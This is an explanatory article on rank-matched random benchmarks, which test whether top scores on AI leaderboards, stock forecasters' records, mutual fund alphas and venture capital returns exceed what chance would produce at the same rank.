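# Rank-matched random benchmarks for testing top scores on AI safety leaderboards

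## What it means for a top score to exceed chance

A rank-matched random benchmark compares a top score in a ranking with the score that chance alone would produce at the same rank, such as second-highest with second-highest. In rankings of fund returns, forecasting contest results and AI model test scores, the winner looks good partly because there were many contestants.

In AI the list is usually a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by their scores on a shared test. Each row is a submission, which consists of a model, its settings and any software around it. The test is made up of items, such as exam questions, programming tasks or, on a safety leaderboard, requests that a model ought to refuse. The score is usually the percentage of items that the submission passes. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, point out that organisations use leaderboards to choose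 models, researchers to claim records and funders to judge progress, although each score is only an average over a small sample of tasks.

AI researchers use "benchmark" for the test itself, which *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) defines as a dataset and a metric that a research community has taken up for comparing methods. A rank-matched random benchmark is a distribution of scores. "Chance" also has two meanings. *BetterBench* asks test developers to publish a random performance level, which on a multiple-choice test is the score of someone who guesses. Few leading models score near that level, so exceeding it proves little about first place. A top score should instead be compared with a chance model, which is a stated random process that would produce the scores if the winner's claimed advantage did not exist.

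### One hundred equal models

Suppose that one hundred developers each enter a model on a 500-item test. Suppose that the models are equally good, with a true pass rate of 80%, and that their errors are independent, so knowing which items one model fails does not help predict which items another will fail. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. On this view, the true pass rate is the average a model would get over that whole population.

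Miller gives the standard error of a pass rate, roughly its typical distance from the true value, as √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.8 and n = 500, this is about 1.8 percentage points. A model picked before the test will therefore score between 76.5% and 83.5% about nineteen times in twenty.

But the leaderboard ranks a hundred such models. The Gwern.net page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution, which for n = 100 is 2.5076 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.79 points, the expected best score is about 84.5%. (The normal curve is an approximation; the exact binomial figure is about a tenth of a point lower.) A formula on the same page gives the expected scores at other ranks. The tenth-best is about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, at 82.3%. By symmetry, the expected lowest score is about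 75.5%, so the scores would span about nine points even though all the models are equally good.

The top score among a hundred models should be compared with the top score expected from a hundred equally able models. Here that expected score is 84.5%, which is exactly what the leader scored. The leader is 4.5 points, or two and a half standard errors, above the average entry. If a model had been named in advance, the probability of a lead that large arising by chance would be about six in a thousand, which most readers would take as strong evidence that the model was better than average. But this model was singled out only because it had the highest score.

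Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, measured how much this changes in practice. Researchers often try many prompts on a language model and report the accuracy of the best one. They usually compare it with the average accuracy of random guessing. Yauney and Mimno instead compared it with the expected accuracy of the best of equally many random guessers. For a two-way question with 100 examples, ten tries raise the baseline from 50% to 57.5%. They then ran six small models, each with up to 200 prompts, on 16 tasks. The best prompt beat the usual baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255, more than a fifth, it failed to beat the stronger one.

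The leader's score exceeds its true rate by 4.5 points, an example of the winner's curse, which is the expected overstatement of a score selected for being the highest. The name comes from auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Xu and colleagues define the curse as the average of observed score minus true score for whichever model ranks first. They extend the definition to every other position and call it rank-induced bias. In the example, that bias is plus 2.3 points at rank ten and minus 4.5 at the bottom. The bias comes from sampling noise, so it can arise even when nobody cheats and the test questions are secret.

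Picking the best candidate by its results also invalidates standard measures of uncertainty, as Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, which provides a correction. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer another in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, and list top-ranked models on leaderboards among its uses. These corrections help estimate how good the winner really is, while a rank-matched benchmark helps judge whether a leaderboard where no model had a real advantage would have had a winner this good.

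### Luck in the items and luck in the draw

The scores of the hundred equal models differ only by luck, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates into data noise and prediction noise. Data noise exists because a different 500 questions would have suited a given model better or worse. Prediction noise exists because the same model may answer the same question differently each time. The variances of the two add up to the total variance. A tester can reduce prediction noise by running every item several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example with pass-or-fail items of evenly spread difficulty, a second answer per item removes a third of the total variance, and no number of answers removes more than two thirds, so reducing the rest requires more items.

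Another kind of luck would remain even in a test of unlimited length. Submissions differ in ability because developers start from different base models, train on different data and choose different settings. Some developers end up with a strong model for reasons unrelated to what they later advertise. The comparable pool is the set of submissions from which such models are drawn.

Suppose instead that the true pass rates in the pool vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that one hundred submissions drawn at random all take the 500-item test. The expected best score is now about 88.5%. If a board's leader has exactly that score, luck in the items cannot explain it, because the best of a hundred models with a true rate of 80% would score that high on fewer than one board in ten thousand. The leader therefore beats the first kind of chance, and it really is better than the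 average entry. But its score is only what the best of a hundred random draws from this pool gets on average, so the ranking would not support a developer's claim that a new training method produced it.

The kind of luck to rule out depends on the claim. A company that just wants a model that refuses dangerous requests has to rule out luck in the items, but doesn't need to know how the model came to be good. Someone claiming that a method, a laboratory or a stock-picker has an edge over the rest of the field must also rule out luck in the draw. This is harder to do, especially when the pool is more varied.

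Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, put both layers into one model. They draw each classifier's true accuracy from a distribution, and then draw its test result given that accuracy. In their simulations 1,000 classifiers take a test of 3,000 items, and the best true accuracy is 90% in every version:

| Classifiers | Expected top score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
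| Equal ability, independent errors | 91.7% | 1.7 points |
| Equal ability, correlated errors | 91.4% | 1.4 points |
| Unequal ability, independent errors | 91.3% | 1.3 points |
| Unequal ability, correlated errors | 91.0% | 1.0 points |

Unequal ability shrinks the winner's curse because weak classifiers have little chance of getting the top score, so fewer models compete for it. In the varied pool above, the leader's true rate is close to 87%, so its score overstates that rate by about two points instead of 4.5. Correlated errors also shrink the curse, because models that fail on the same items are not really separate attempts. Miller expects such correlation even between unrelated models, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected top score among the hundred equal models falls from 84.5% to about 83.2%. The independent case is therefore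 a simple starting point that probably overstates how much luck in the items raises the top score.

In their simulations, Møllersen and Holsbø also add a truly better classifier to the thousand equal, independent ones. Its advantage would be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison, but the new classifier has only a 10% chance of matching the expected top score of the others. A raw comparison with first place can therefore miss real progress, while a comparison with the average can suggest progress that hasn't occurred.

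### The rule for any rank

An order statistic is the value at a given position in a sorted sample. Ranks here start from the top, as on a leaderboard, so k = 1 is the best score rather than the smallest value, as it would be in a textbook.

The survival function S(x) is the share of submissions in the pool that score above x. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) uses it to build a benchmark for each rank among venture capital investors. Where scores can tie, as percentages on a finite test can, S(x) should also include submissions that score exactly x.

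The rule for ranks then takes one step of reasoning. The k-th best of N scores reaches x exactly when at least k of the N scores reach x. If the draws are independent, each reaches x with probability S(x), so the number that do is a binomial count, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Hence

P(k-th best ≥ x) = the sum, over j from k to N, of C(N, j) · S(x)^j · (1 − S(x))^(N−j)

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of N. For first place the sum collapses to 1 − (1 − S(x))^N, which is one minus the chance that all N draws fall short. With the observed k-th best score in place of x, the result is the tail probability at that rank: the chance that the k-th best random score is at least as high as the one on the board.

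Møllersen and Holsbø's title refers to a contest to predict coin flips. A program that claims to predict a fair coin has a probability of 0.0002 of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right. If 1,000 such programs enter, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9998^1000, or 0.18. In nearly one contest in five, the winner would therefore appear to be at least 90% accurate without any ability to predict the flips.

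On the long form, how surprising a score of 84% is depends on its rank. Each of the hundred equal models has about a 1.3% chance of reaching 84%, so the top score reaches it on about 73% of boards, the second-highest on about 37%, and the tenth-highest on fewer than one in a million. A tenth-place score of 84% is therefore strong evidence against this chance model, even if the top score is unremarkable. The top score alone would need to be about 86% to have a tail probability under 5%.

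The Gwern.net page describes a shortcut for simulating the k-th best of N random draws. Whatever the shape of the pool, the share of it that scores above that draw follows a Beta(k, N + 1 − k) distribution, with mean k/(N + 1). An analyst can draw that share at random and look up the corresponding score, without generating the other N − 1 entries.

### Heavy tails

The rule depends on the pool only through S(x), and for the first few ranks what matters is how fast S(x) falls at high scores. Percentage scores are the easy case because they can't exceed 100%. If the number of equally capable models rises from 100 to 10,000, the expected best score rises only from 84.5% to about 87%.

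Investment returns have no ceiling. In the venture capital data of Knicker and colleagues, a start-up's multiple is the money it raises in its next funding round divided by the money it raised in the current one. Most multiples are near or below one, and a few are around ten. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values like these are common enough to dominate averages. Heavy tails are usually described by a power law, S(x) ≈ A·x^(−α) for large x, where a smaller tail index α means a heavier tail. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) puts α at about 2.7 to 2.9 for daily losses on the S&P 500 share index. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites work that found indices below 1 for the financial returns from some technological innovations. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite and the sample average never converges, because a single new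 record can outweigh everything before it.

The best of N draws typically lies near the point where S(x) = 1/N, which is x = (A·N)^(1/α). Having 100 times as many entries therefore multiplies the typical best result by 100^(1/α), which is about 5 for α = 2.8, 10 for α = 2, and 100 for α = 1. The leader on a long list of investors may have earned many times the average return, but still less than the best of an equal number of random portfolios would have earned.

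## Stock forecasters and mutual funds against simulated records

Most stock market forecasts after the crash of 1929 proved too optimistic. According to Kapuria-Foreman in *The Cowles Commission*, Alfred Cowles closed his forecasting service in Colorado Springs and began checking his rivals' records. His work produced an early rank-matched comparison.

In *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, Cowles (1933) examined 24 financial publications that predicted the market's direction between January 1928 and June 1932. As a group, they did 4% a year worse than the average random record. In 1931, when the market lost 54%, they issued sixteen bullish forecasts for every three bearish ones, according to a passage that the finance blog The Irrelevant Investor reproduces.

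A poor average doesn't rule out a few good forecasters, and some of the 24 had done well. To judge them, Cowles made 24 imaginary records. He shuffled cards and drew one at random, according to the historian Walter Friedman, who is quoted in Pacific Standard's *The Goofy Origins and Dismal Track Record of Modern Economic Forecasting*. Cowles said the records represented "random action at random intervals", so chance determined both the advice and when it changed. Edwards (2013), an index strategist at S&P Dow Jones Indices, points out that Cowles did this more than a decade before physicists at Los Alamos made simulation by random draws famous.

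The real forecasters' largest gains were no larger than those of the best imaginary record, but their largest losses tended to exceed those of the worst one. Cowles concluded that the most successful forecasters did little, if any, better than chance, and that some evidence suggested the least successful did worse than chance.

The second finding is odd, because a reliably wrong forecaster is as informative as a reliably right one. A simpler explanation is that the forecasters tended to be optimistic, which loses money in a falling market, while the random records had no such tendency. Cowles later counted more than four bullish forecasts for every bearish one. If optimism explains the finding, the random records differed from the forecasters in more than skill.

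Cowles also had only one imaginary set of 24 records. If the real forecasters had been guessing in the same way as the cards, the best of them would still have beaten the best imaginary record half the time. A single set therefore can't provide a tail probability. Estimating one takes thousands of sets, which were impractical to produce by shuffling cards.

### The best of eleven

By 1944 Cowles had longer records for 11 of the forecasters, including seven whose records covered fifteen and a half years. In *Stock Market Forecasting*, Cowles (1944) had two readers grade how bullish each forecast was. An imaginary investor put all their money into shares on a fully bullish forecast, half on a doubtful one, and none on a fully bearish one. Cowles compared the results with a "random forecasting record", which rose or fell half as much as the market because random advice would on average keep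 half the money in shares.

The 11 forecasters beat that record by an average of 0.2% a year. The best beat it by 6.02% a year, and the worst trailed it by 5.62%. Cowles warned that the top figure had to be discounted because the best of 11 attempts made without any ability "might show a considerable degree of success". He added that the worst forecaster had been wrong almost as much as the best had been right. Both were 5.82 percentage points from the group's average. Luck tends to produce such symmetry, but an even mix of good and bad forecasters would too.

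Cowles then looked up the winner's earlier forecasts, which went back to 1903 and had been made by three successive forecasters with the same general approach. Over the full 40 years, an investor who followed the forecasts would have earned 14.2% a year, against 10.9% from holding the shares in the Dow Jones industrial average throughout. Cowles had not used the years before 1928 to choose this forecaster, so the winner's curse does not affect them in the same way, though the 40-year figure also includes the years that won it first place. Cowles thought the record was probably "not entirely accidental".

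As support, he cited evidence that price movements tend to continue. In 1,200 months of share prices, the direction of one month's movement continued into the next 748 times and reversed 450 times. *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* (Dimand and Veloce, 2010) reports that Cowles himself and Holbrook Working both showed in 1960 that this pattern was partly an artifact of averaging prices within each period.

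Cowles's verdict on William Peter Hamilton has held up less well. Hamilton, editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, was the best-known practitioner of the Dow Theory, a method of reading the market's trend from share price averages. Cowles found that 45 of Hamilton's 90 calls were right. According to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, Cowles calculated that an investor who followed the calls from 1904 to 1929 would have earned 12% a year, against 15.5% from holding the Dow Jones shares.

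In *The Dow Theory*, Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998) re-examined the same editorials and reached the opposite conclusion. Hamilton's calls had high Sharpe ratios (return above the safe interest rate per unit of volatility) and positive risk-adjusted returns. Dimand and Veloce explain that Cowles had compared returns without adjusting them for risk. A strategy that stays out of shares part of the time can earn less than the market and still earn more than its risk would justify. Robert Rhea, another writer on the Dow Theory, had published a similar objection in 1933.

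So the choice of score can reverse the result even before rank is considered. Even the revised score doesn't settle whether Hamilton had skill. He was the most famous chartist on Wall Street, and fame selects for good records much as a ranking does, so his score probably also needs a discount like the one Cowles applied to the best of 11.

### How the mutual fund bootstrap works

Studies of mutual funds deal with both problems by adjusting returns for risk and simulating thousands of rankings. They measure performance by alpha, the part of a fund's return that its exposure to broad market risks does not explain. They simulate the rankings with a six-step bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data.

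1. For each fund, the analyst estimates alpha with a regression on monthly returns:

   R − Rf = a + b·(RM − Rf) + s·SMB + h·HML + m·MOM + e

R is the fund's return, Rf the return on Treasury bills and RM the return on the whole share market. SMB is the return on small companies minus that on large ones. HML is the return on shares that are cheap relative to the companies' book value, minus that on expensive ones. MOM is the return on recent winners minus that on recent losers. Some versions leave out MOM. The intercept a is the estimated alpha, and the residual e is the part of a given month's return that the other terms don't explain.

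2. The analyst subtracts each fund's alpha from all its monthly returns. Every fund now has an alpha of exactly zero over its history, but keeps its volatility and its exposure to the market.

3. The analyst draws months at random, with replacement, to make a simulated history. Some months appear several times and others not at all.

4. The analyst runs the regression again for every fund on the simulated history. The new alphas differ from zero, and all of that difference is luck.

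5. The analyst sorts the funds and records the values at chosen percentiles. The sorting usually goes by the t-statistic, which is alpha divided by its standard error. Sorting by alpha itself would fill the top ranks with volatile or short-lived funds, whose alphas are the least precise.

6. After thousands of repetitions, the analyst compares each real percentile with the simulated values of the same percentile. The share of runs in which the simulated value is at least as high is the tail probability at that rank.

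Percentiles here do the work of ranks. Among 3,156 funds, the 99th percentile is roughly the 32nd-best fund. The months play the part of test items, and the chance model gives every fund the same true alpha, like the hundred equal models earlier. (The venture capital study works differently, by drawing investments from a common pool.)

The binomial rule would be quicker, but it assumes independent draws from a single distribution, and funds violate both assumptions. In their 2005 working paper, Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues rejected a normal distribution for the alphas of about half their funds. They considered modelling the correlations between funds directly, but decided that nobody could estimate them precisely for thousands of funds, many of which never operated at the same time. Resampling the actual returns avoids the need to specify a distribution.

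### Two bootstraps and two conclusions

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, applied the method to US share funds from 1975 to 2002 and concluded that a sizable minority of managers had real skill. In the working paper, 29 of the 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns had an alpha above 10% a year after costs, when luck alone should have produced nine. The 29th-best fund had therefore reached a level that only about the top nine should have reached by luck.

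Kosowski and colleagues found that luck was extremely unlikely to explain the alphas of the top tenth of funds. The evidence was strongest among funds that buy growth stocks. After 1990, it appeared only among funds closer to the very top, which the researchers attributed to a large number of new managers without talent, some of whom reached the top by chance.

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied 3,156 US share funds over the 273 months from January 1984 to September 2006, with 10,000 simulation runs. They ran the comparison on net returns, which investors receive after fees, and on gross returns, which add back the costs in a fund's published expense ratio. With the three-factor version of the regression, which omits MOM, the t-statistics were:

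| Percentile | Simulated average | Actual, net | Runs below actual, net | Actual, gross | Runs below actual, gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | −1.32 | −2.34 | 0.05% | −1.72 | 5.75% |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | 0.04% | −0.06 | 38.87% |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 8.17% | 1.59 | 90.01% |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 30.55% | 2.04 | 92.10% |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 57.42% | 3.03 | 96.66% |

Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year, after costs, for as long as they were in the sample. Fama and French remark that such managers are sure to be hailed as highly skilled, but in about 92% of the simulation runs, a set of funds with no true alpha had a better 90th percentile. At the 99th percentile, the real funds did about as well as the simulated ones, and slightly worse with the four-factor regression.

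Zero alpha in net returns means a manager picks shares just well enough to cover the fund's costs. The net comparison therefore assumes that every simulated fund has a manager with some skill, and the real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every percentile. In gross returns, the top percentiles were higher than luck would usually make them, with a tail probability of about 3% at the 99th percentile. Fama and French concluded that some managers have skill, but that few have enough to cover their costs.

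They did not treat these percentages as a formal test, because the more percentiles one checks, the more likely one is to look striking by luck, and neighbouring percentiles tend to move together. They could have picked one percentile in advance, but preferred to look at all of them and draw looser conclusions.

The two studies cover different years, which could explain part of the disagreement. They also differ at the third step. Kosowski and colleagues resampled each fund separately, and in their main version they shuffled only the residuals and left the market returns in their original order. Fama and French resampled jointly, drawing one set of months per run and applying it to every fund and to the market returns.

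Suppose two hundred funds all own the same technology shares, which had one spectacular month. With separate resampling, some funds get that month twice in a given run and others miss it, so the luck largely cancels out across the group. With joint resampling, all two hundred funds get it twice or all miss it, so the simulated percentiles vary much more from run to run. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2015) ran both methods on UK share funds and found this effect, with wider confidence intervals under joint resampling. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck under separate resampling, and all failed under joint resampling.

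The effect of correlated errors depends on rank, as the hundred equal models from earlier show. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected tenth-best score falls from 82.3% to about 81.6%. But the score that the tenth-best model has a 5% chance of reaching rises from about 82.9% to about 83.7%, because shared luck sometimes raises all the scores together. The same threshold for first place barely changes and, if anything, falls slightly. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore infer skill too readily a little way down the ranking, while first place is less affected.

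Kosowski and colleagues knew of the problem and reported that their results still held when they allowed for correlated residuals. The disagreement between the two studies lasted more than a decade.

### How often each method is wrong

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested the bootstraps on simulated data in which they knew each fund's true alpha. They started from real funds with complete histories, set most of the alphas to zero, and gave a known positive alpha to a few funds chosen at random. They then resampled the months to produce a simulated history that stood in for the actual one, and deleted months so that the funds' lifespans matched those in the full database. They ran each bootstrap on this history and compared its results with the alphas they had assigned. They repeated the assignment of alphas 1,000 times, with 100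 rounds of deletions each time.

An exercise like this measures a test's size and power. Size is how often the test indicates skill when no fund has any, and it should equal the significance level the analyst chose. Power is how often the test detects skill that exists.

Separate resampling produced false findings of skill far too often. At a significance level of 5%, and with at least 60 months of returns for every fund, its false alarm rate was 8.5% for the top fund and up to 23.2% at the 90th percentile. In a larger sample covering 1984 to 2018, the rate reached about 40% at some percentiles when it should have been 10%. Harvey and Liu's simulations, which keep the main features of real fund data, contradict an earlier claim by Huang and colleagues (2020) that the method has the correct false alarm rate in very large samples.

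Correlated residuals are only part of the reason. Harvey and Liu also tried a hybrid that resampled the residuals jointly but left the market returns in their original order. It usually gave fewer false alarms than separate resampling, but still too many. The false alarm rate came close to the right level only when the same draw of months supplied both the residuals and the market returns, as in Fama and French's method.

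That method had the opposite fault. Fama and French included any fund with at least eight months of returns. At a significance level of 10%, Harvey and Liu found a false alarm rate of only 5% at the 99th percentile, but the method had very little power. Harvey and Liu gave one fund in twenty an information ratio of 0.75, meaning that its yearly alpha was three-quarters of the yearly volatility of its residuals. Fama and French's method detected that some funds had skill at most 15% of the time, whichever percentile the analyst used, although the highest alpha in these simulations averaged more than 13% a year.

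### Undersampling

The fault lies in how joint resampling treats funds with short lives. Each run draws months from the whole period, and a fund's simulated history includes only the drawn months in which the fund existed. A fund that existed for 23 months of a much longer period gets 23 months on average, but when Harvey and Liu repeated the draw a million times for such a fund, the number ranged from 11 to about 42. They call it undersampling when a draw contains fewer months than the fund really had.

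With few observations, a regression can fit the data almost perfectly by chance, which makes the standard error very small and the t-statistic very large. The four-factor regression estimates five numbers for each fund. If returns are normally distributed, a fund with no skill has a t-statistic above 5 in about one of 20,000 samples with 23 months of data, and in about one of 130 with eight months.

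Fama and French had noticed that a simulation run could draw too many months for some funds and too few for others. They argued that the two errors would roughly offset each other, and that their tests were slightly biased towards finding skill that wasn't there. Harvey and Liu showed why the errors don't offset. Cutting a fund's sample from 24 months to 12 makes the tail of its t-statistic's distribution much fatter, but increasing it to 36 hardly changes the distribution, which is already close to normal at 24. The undersampled funds therefore raise the top simulated percentiles and the oversampled ones don't bring them back down, so the benchmark for the real funds is too high. In Harvey and Liu's data, 371 of 4,007 funds had 24 months of returns or fewer.

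The simplest remedy is to require at least 60 months of history from each fund. In the 1984 to 1988 sample, where this meant a complete history, the false alarm rate came close to its intended level, and the power of a test on the top fund rose from 5.6% to 22.4%. But the rule excludes more than a quarter of the funds, and because weak funds tend to close early, it partly selects for survivors.

Harvey and Liu therefore devised a second remedy, which keeps every fund with at least 12 months of returns. Before the joint simulation, the analyst resamples each fund separately, using only the months in which it existed, and notes the 25th and 75th percentiles of its simulated t-statistics. The fund's plausible range extends beyond each percentile by twice the distance between them. If a fund's t-statistic falls outside its range in a joint run, the analyst leaves the fund out of that run. This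 removed an average of only 15 of 2,876 funds per run, and the funds removed varied between runs. The remedy brought the false alarm rate back to 10% at every percentile they examined except the very top, and it also raised power. Harvey and Liu found the multiple of two by trial and error on mutual fund data, and they advise repeating the search for other kinds of data.

With these corrections, they place the evidence for skilled managers somewhere between the two earlier studies.

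### When a top score falls inside its benchmark

Even the corrected method had a power of only 22.4% when one fund in twenty was skilled. Harvey and Liu attribute this more to the difficulty of the problem than to the method. The arithmetic supports this view. Over five years, an information ratio of 0.75 gives an expected t-statistic of about 0.75 × √5, or 1.7. The best unskilled fund averaged 2.65 because there were so many unskilled funds, and the best skilled fund averaged only 2.94. When Harvey and Liu ranked the funds by alpha instead, the best unskilled fund had the higher alpha on average.

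A top score that is no better than the benchmark for its rank can be weak evidence against skill. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that no fund is skilled and that one in twenty has an information ratio of 0.75. A test with a 10% false alarm rate would give a negative result 90% of the time in the first case and 77.6% of the time in the second. A negative result should therefore raise the probability that no fund is skilled from 50% to only about 54%, while a positive result would lower it to about 31%.

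Harvey and Liu also tried a more generous case, in which one fund in ten was skilled and the information ratio was 1. Power at the 99th percentile then reached 66.3%, and a result within the benchmark would raise the probability of no skill to about 73%. At the 90th percentile, power was only 37.5%, even though exactly a tenth of the funds were skilled, because many skilled funds had mediocre luck and many unskilled ones had good luck. One outlier can decide a test based on the single top fund. Such tests gave too many false alarms in the 2014 to 2018 sample and too few in the 1984 to 2018 sample. Harvey and Liu recommend a percentile just below the top, such as the 99th.

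Fama and French had said that their tests did have power, but they were asking a different question, how widely skill varies among funds. They gave every fund a random true alpha, positive or negative, and varied the spread until the simulated rankings resembled the real ones. A standard deviation of about 1.25% a year fitted best for gross returns, and they could rule out values below 0.75% or above 1.75%. Data on thousands of funds can be enough to estimate this spread, because a wider spread shifts many percentiles at once. The same data are much less useful for detecting whether a handful of good funds exist, and even less useful for identifying them. The 1.25% estimate is probably somewhat low, since undersampling inflates the simulated tails at any assumed spread.

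Cowles's first study has the same limitation. With 24 forecasters and four and a half years of data, a few moderately skilled forecasters could easily have been impossible to tell from lucky ones. A longer record would have helped, because the expected t-statistic grows with the square root of the record's length. At an information ratio of 0.75, it is 1.7 after five years and about 3.4 after twenty. This is a good reason to give more weight to the 40-year record that Cowles found than to the same forecaster's first place among the 11.

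## Venture capital portfolios and the rank benchmark formula

Venture capital investors buy stakes in young private companies, and a handful of those companies usually produce most of the profit. The mutual fund bootstrap doesn't suit these stakes because they have no monthly market price to resample. Knicker and colleagues instead kept the outcomes of real deals and replaced each investor's choice of companies with a random one.

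### Random portfolios under constraints

Their data come from Crunchbase, a database of publicly announced funding rounds. They cover companies founded between 2010 and 2022, and investors with at least two deals in that period. Start-ups raise money in a sequence of rounds that begins with a seed round and continues with Series A, B and C. The study examines each step from one round to the next, with 26,522 start-ups and 8,249 investors in total. (The first figure is the sum of the counts for the three steps, so it probably includes some companies more than once.)

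A start-up's multiple is the size of its next funding round divided by the size of its current one, or zero if the company raises nothing more within three years. An investor's score is the simple average of its companies' multiples, and a company counts in full for each investor in the round. The average multiple is about 1.78 for companies and 1.47 for investors. About 18% of portfolios score zero because none of their companies raised another round.

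Knicker and colleagues build a random portfolio by replacing each of an investor's deals with a random deal from the same year, industry group and region. An investor with three deals in European health companies in 2016 gets three random deals from that year, industry and region, and its random score is the average of their multiples. The draws are with replacement, so the same deal can come up more than once. The researchers repeat this 1,000 times for every investor.

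Under these constraints, an investor who moved into the right industry a year before everyone else gets no credit for skill, because its random counterpart makes the same move. The test also can't show whether venture capitalists as a group choose well. The random deals all come from companies that some venture capitalist had already picked, and the random portfolios have the same average multiple as the real ones. The test can detect only differences between investors who were active in the same places at the same times.

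### The density at each rank

The binomial rule gives the chance that the k-th best random score reaches a given level. Knicker and colleagues use the matching density, which shows how likely each value is:

f_k(x) ∝ S(x)^(k−1) · ρ(x) · F(x)^(N−k)

Here x is a portfolio multiple and N is the number of investors. The researchers pool the random portfolios of all investors into one distribution. ρ(x) is the density of that distribution at x, S(x) is the share of it above x, and F(x) = 1 − S(x) is the share at or below x.

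Each factor covers one group of investors. For the k-th best score to equal x, k − 1 investors must score above x, which has probability S(x)^(k−1). One must score x, which contributes ρ(x). The other N − k must score below x, which has probability F(x)^(N−k).

The product describes one way of dividing the investors into those groups. There are N!/((k−1)!(N−k)!) ways, and this number is the constant that turns the "∝" into an equals sign, as Balakrishnan (2007), in *Permanents, Order Statistics, Outliers, and Robustness*, shows for independent draws from one distribution. Knicker and colleagues get the same result by dividing f_k by the total area under its curve. From the normalised density g_k they calculate a mean, a standard deviation and a z-score for each rank:

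μ_k = ∫ x · g_k(x) dx

σ_k² = ∫ (x − μ_k)² · g_k(x) dx

z_k = (observed k-th best multiple − μ_k) / σ_k

A positive z-score means that the investor at rank k did better than the average k-th best random portfolio.

Suppose there are 1,000 investors and S(x) = x^(−3) for multiples above 1. The average multiple is then 1.5, close to the real 1.47. The formula gives an expected best multiple of 13.5, with a standard deviation of 9.2, and an expected fiftieth-best of 2.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.13. A winner with a multiple of 20 has a z-score of 0.7, which is unremarkable, while a fiftieth-placed investor with a multiple of 3.1 has a z-score of about 3. Knicker and colleagues also plot a wide, strongly skewed curve for first place and a narrow one for fiftieth.

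### Top investors at or below the benchmark

In the real data, the lowest-ranked investors had z-scores around zero, though from Series A to Series B the very worst investors did slightly better than their benchmark. The top investors tended to have negative z-scores, although the very best came closer to the benchmark mean. Almost all z-scores lay between −2 and 2. Knicker and colleagues conclude that even the highest-ranked portfolios did no better than random ones at the same rank.

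A slightly negative z-score at the top is weak evidence that an investor did worse than chance, because the mean of a strongly right-skewed distribution lies above its typical value. A run of negative z-scores is not much stronger evidence than a single one, because scores at neighbouring ranks are positively correlated.

The researchers also compared the full distributions of multiples for real and random portfolios. Multiples below 0.1 were a little less common among real portfolios than random ones, and so were multiples of exactly zero. Multiples of 5 or more were about equally common in both.

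They compared the distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. They ran it separately on the portfolios below and above a cut-off, which they moved across the whole range of multiples. For portfolios below the cut-off, the difference became significant at the 5% level once the cut-off was high enough to include the lower part of the main body of portfolios. They found no reliable difference for portfolios above the cut-off, wherever they set it.

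The second result is less informative than it looks, because with few data only a much larger gap is significant. Against a very large random sample, the gap must be at least about 1.36/√n to be significant at the 5% level, where n is the number of real portfolios. This is 1.5 percentage points for 8,000 portfolios but nearly 14 for 100. Cutting both samples at the same multiple also hides any difference in how many portfolios exceed it, so the test compares only how they are spread above the cut-off. High multiples were about as common in the real portfolios as in the random ones, which is better evidence on big successes.

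Even a correct benchmark might miss a good deal of skill here. Suppose one in twenty investors in the example above can earn multiples 50% higher than chance would give. The expected best multiple rises only from 13.5 to 14.1, which is small compared with its standard deviation of 9.2. The expected fiftieth-best multiple rises by about 0.1, or 0.8 of its standard deviation. A comparison at either rank would usually fail to detect these investors, although a 50% advantage would matter a great deal to anyone choosing where to invest.

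### Earnings forecasts with reshuffled errors

In an appendix, Knicker and colleagues apply a similar idea to financial analysts, who predict companies' earnings but, unlike venture capitalists, have no direct influence on them. The data run from 2012 to 2019 and contain about 460,000 observations from 2,810 analysts, covering US companies that at least ten analysts followed. The analysts forecast annual earnings per share zero to eleven months before the company announces them.

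The researchers divide earnings per share by the share price to make companies comparable. An analyst's error on a company is the absolute difference between forecast and result, divided by the result. This makes the error enormous when a company earned almost nothing, so a few companies can dominate an analyst's average. Most errors are small, but their distribution has a heavy tail.

The chance model randomly reassigns all the errors on one company, in one year and at one horizon, among the analysts who made them. An analyst who covers an unpredictable company still gets an error from that company, though possibly one a colleague made. Reshuffling therefore preserves the difficulty of each analyst's assignments and removes any consistent difference between analysts. It also preserves shared habits such as optimism. The average forecast was too optimistic throughout the period, though less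 so as the announcement approached, and the reshuffled records contain the same optimism. The imaginary records that Cowles made with cards lacked his forecasters' optimism, which made his comparison harder to interpret.

The best real records were slightly worse than the best reshuffled ones, especially at long horizons. They should have been better if some analysts were consistently more accurate. The least accurate analysts were about as inaccurate as reshuffling would produce, or perhaps slightly worse. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests showed no significant difference except for a weak signal among the most accurate analysts. Knicker and colleagues compare only the distributions here and don't report z-scores by rank.

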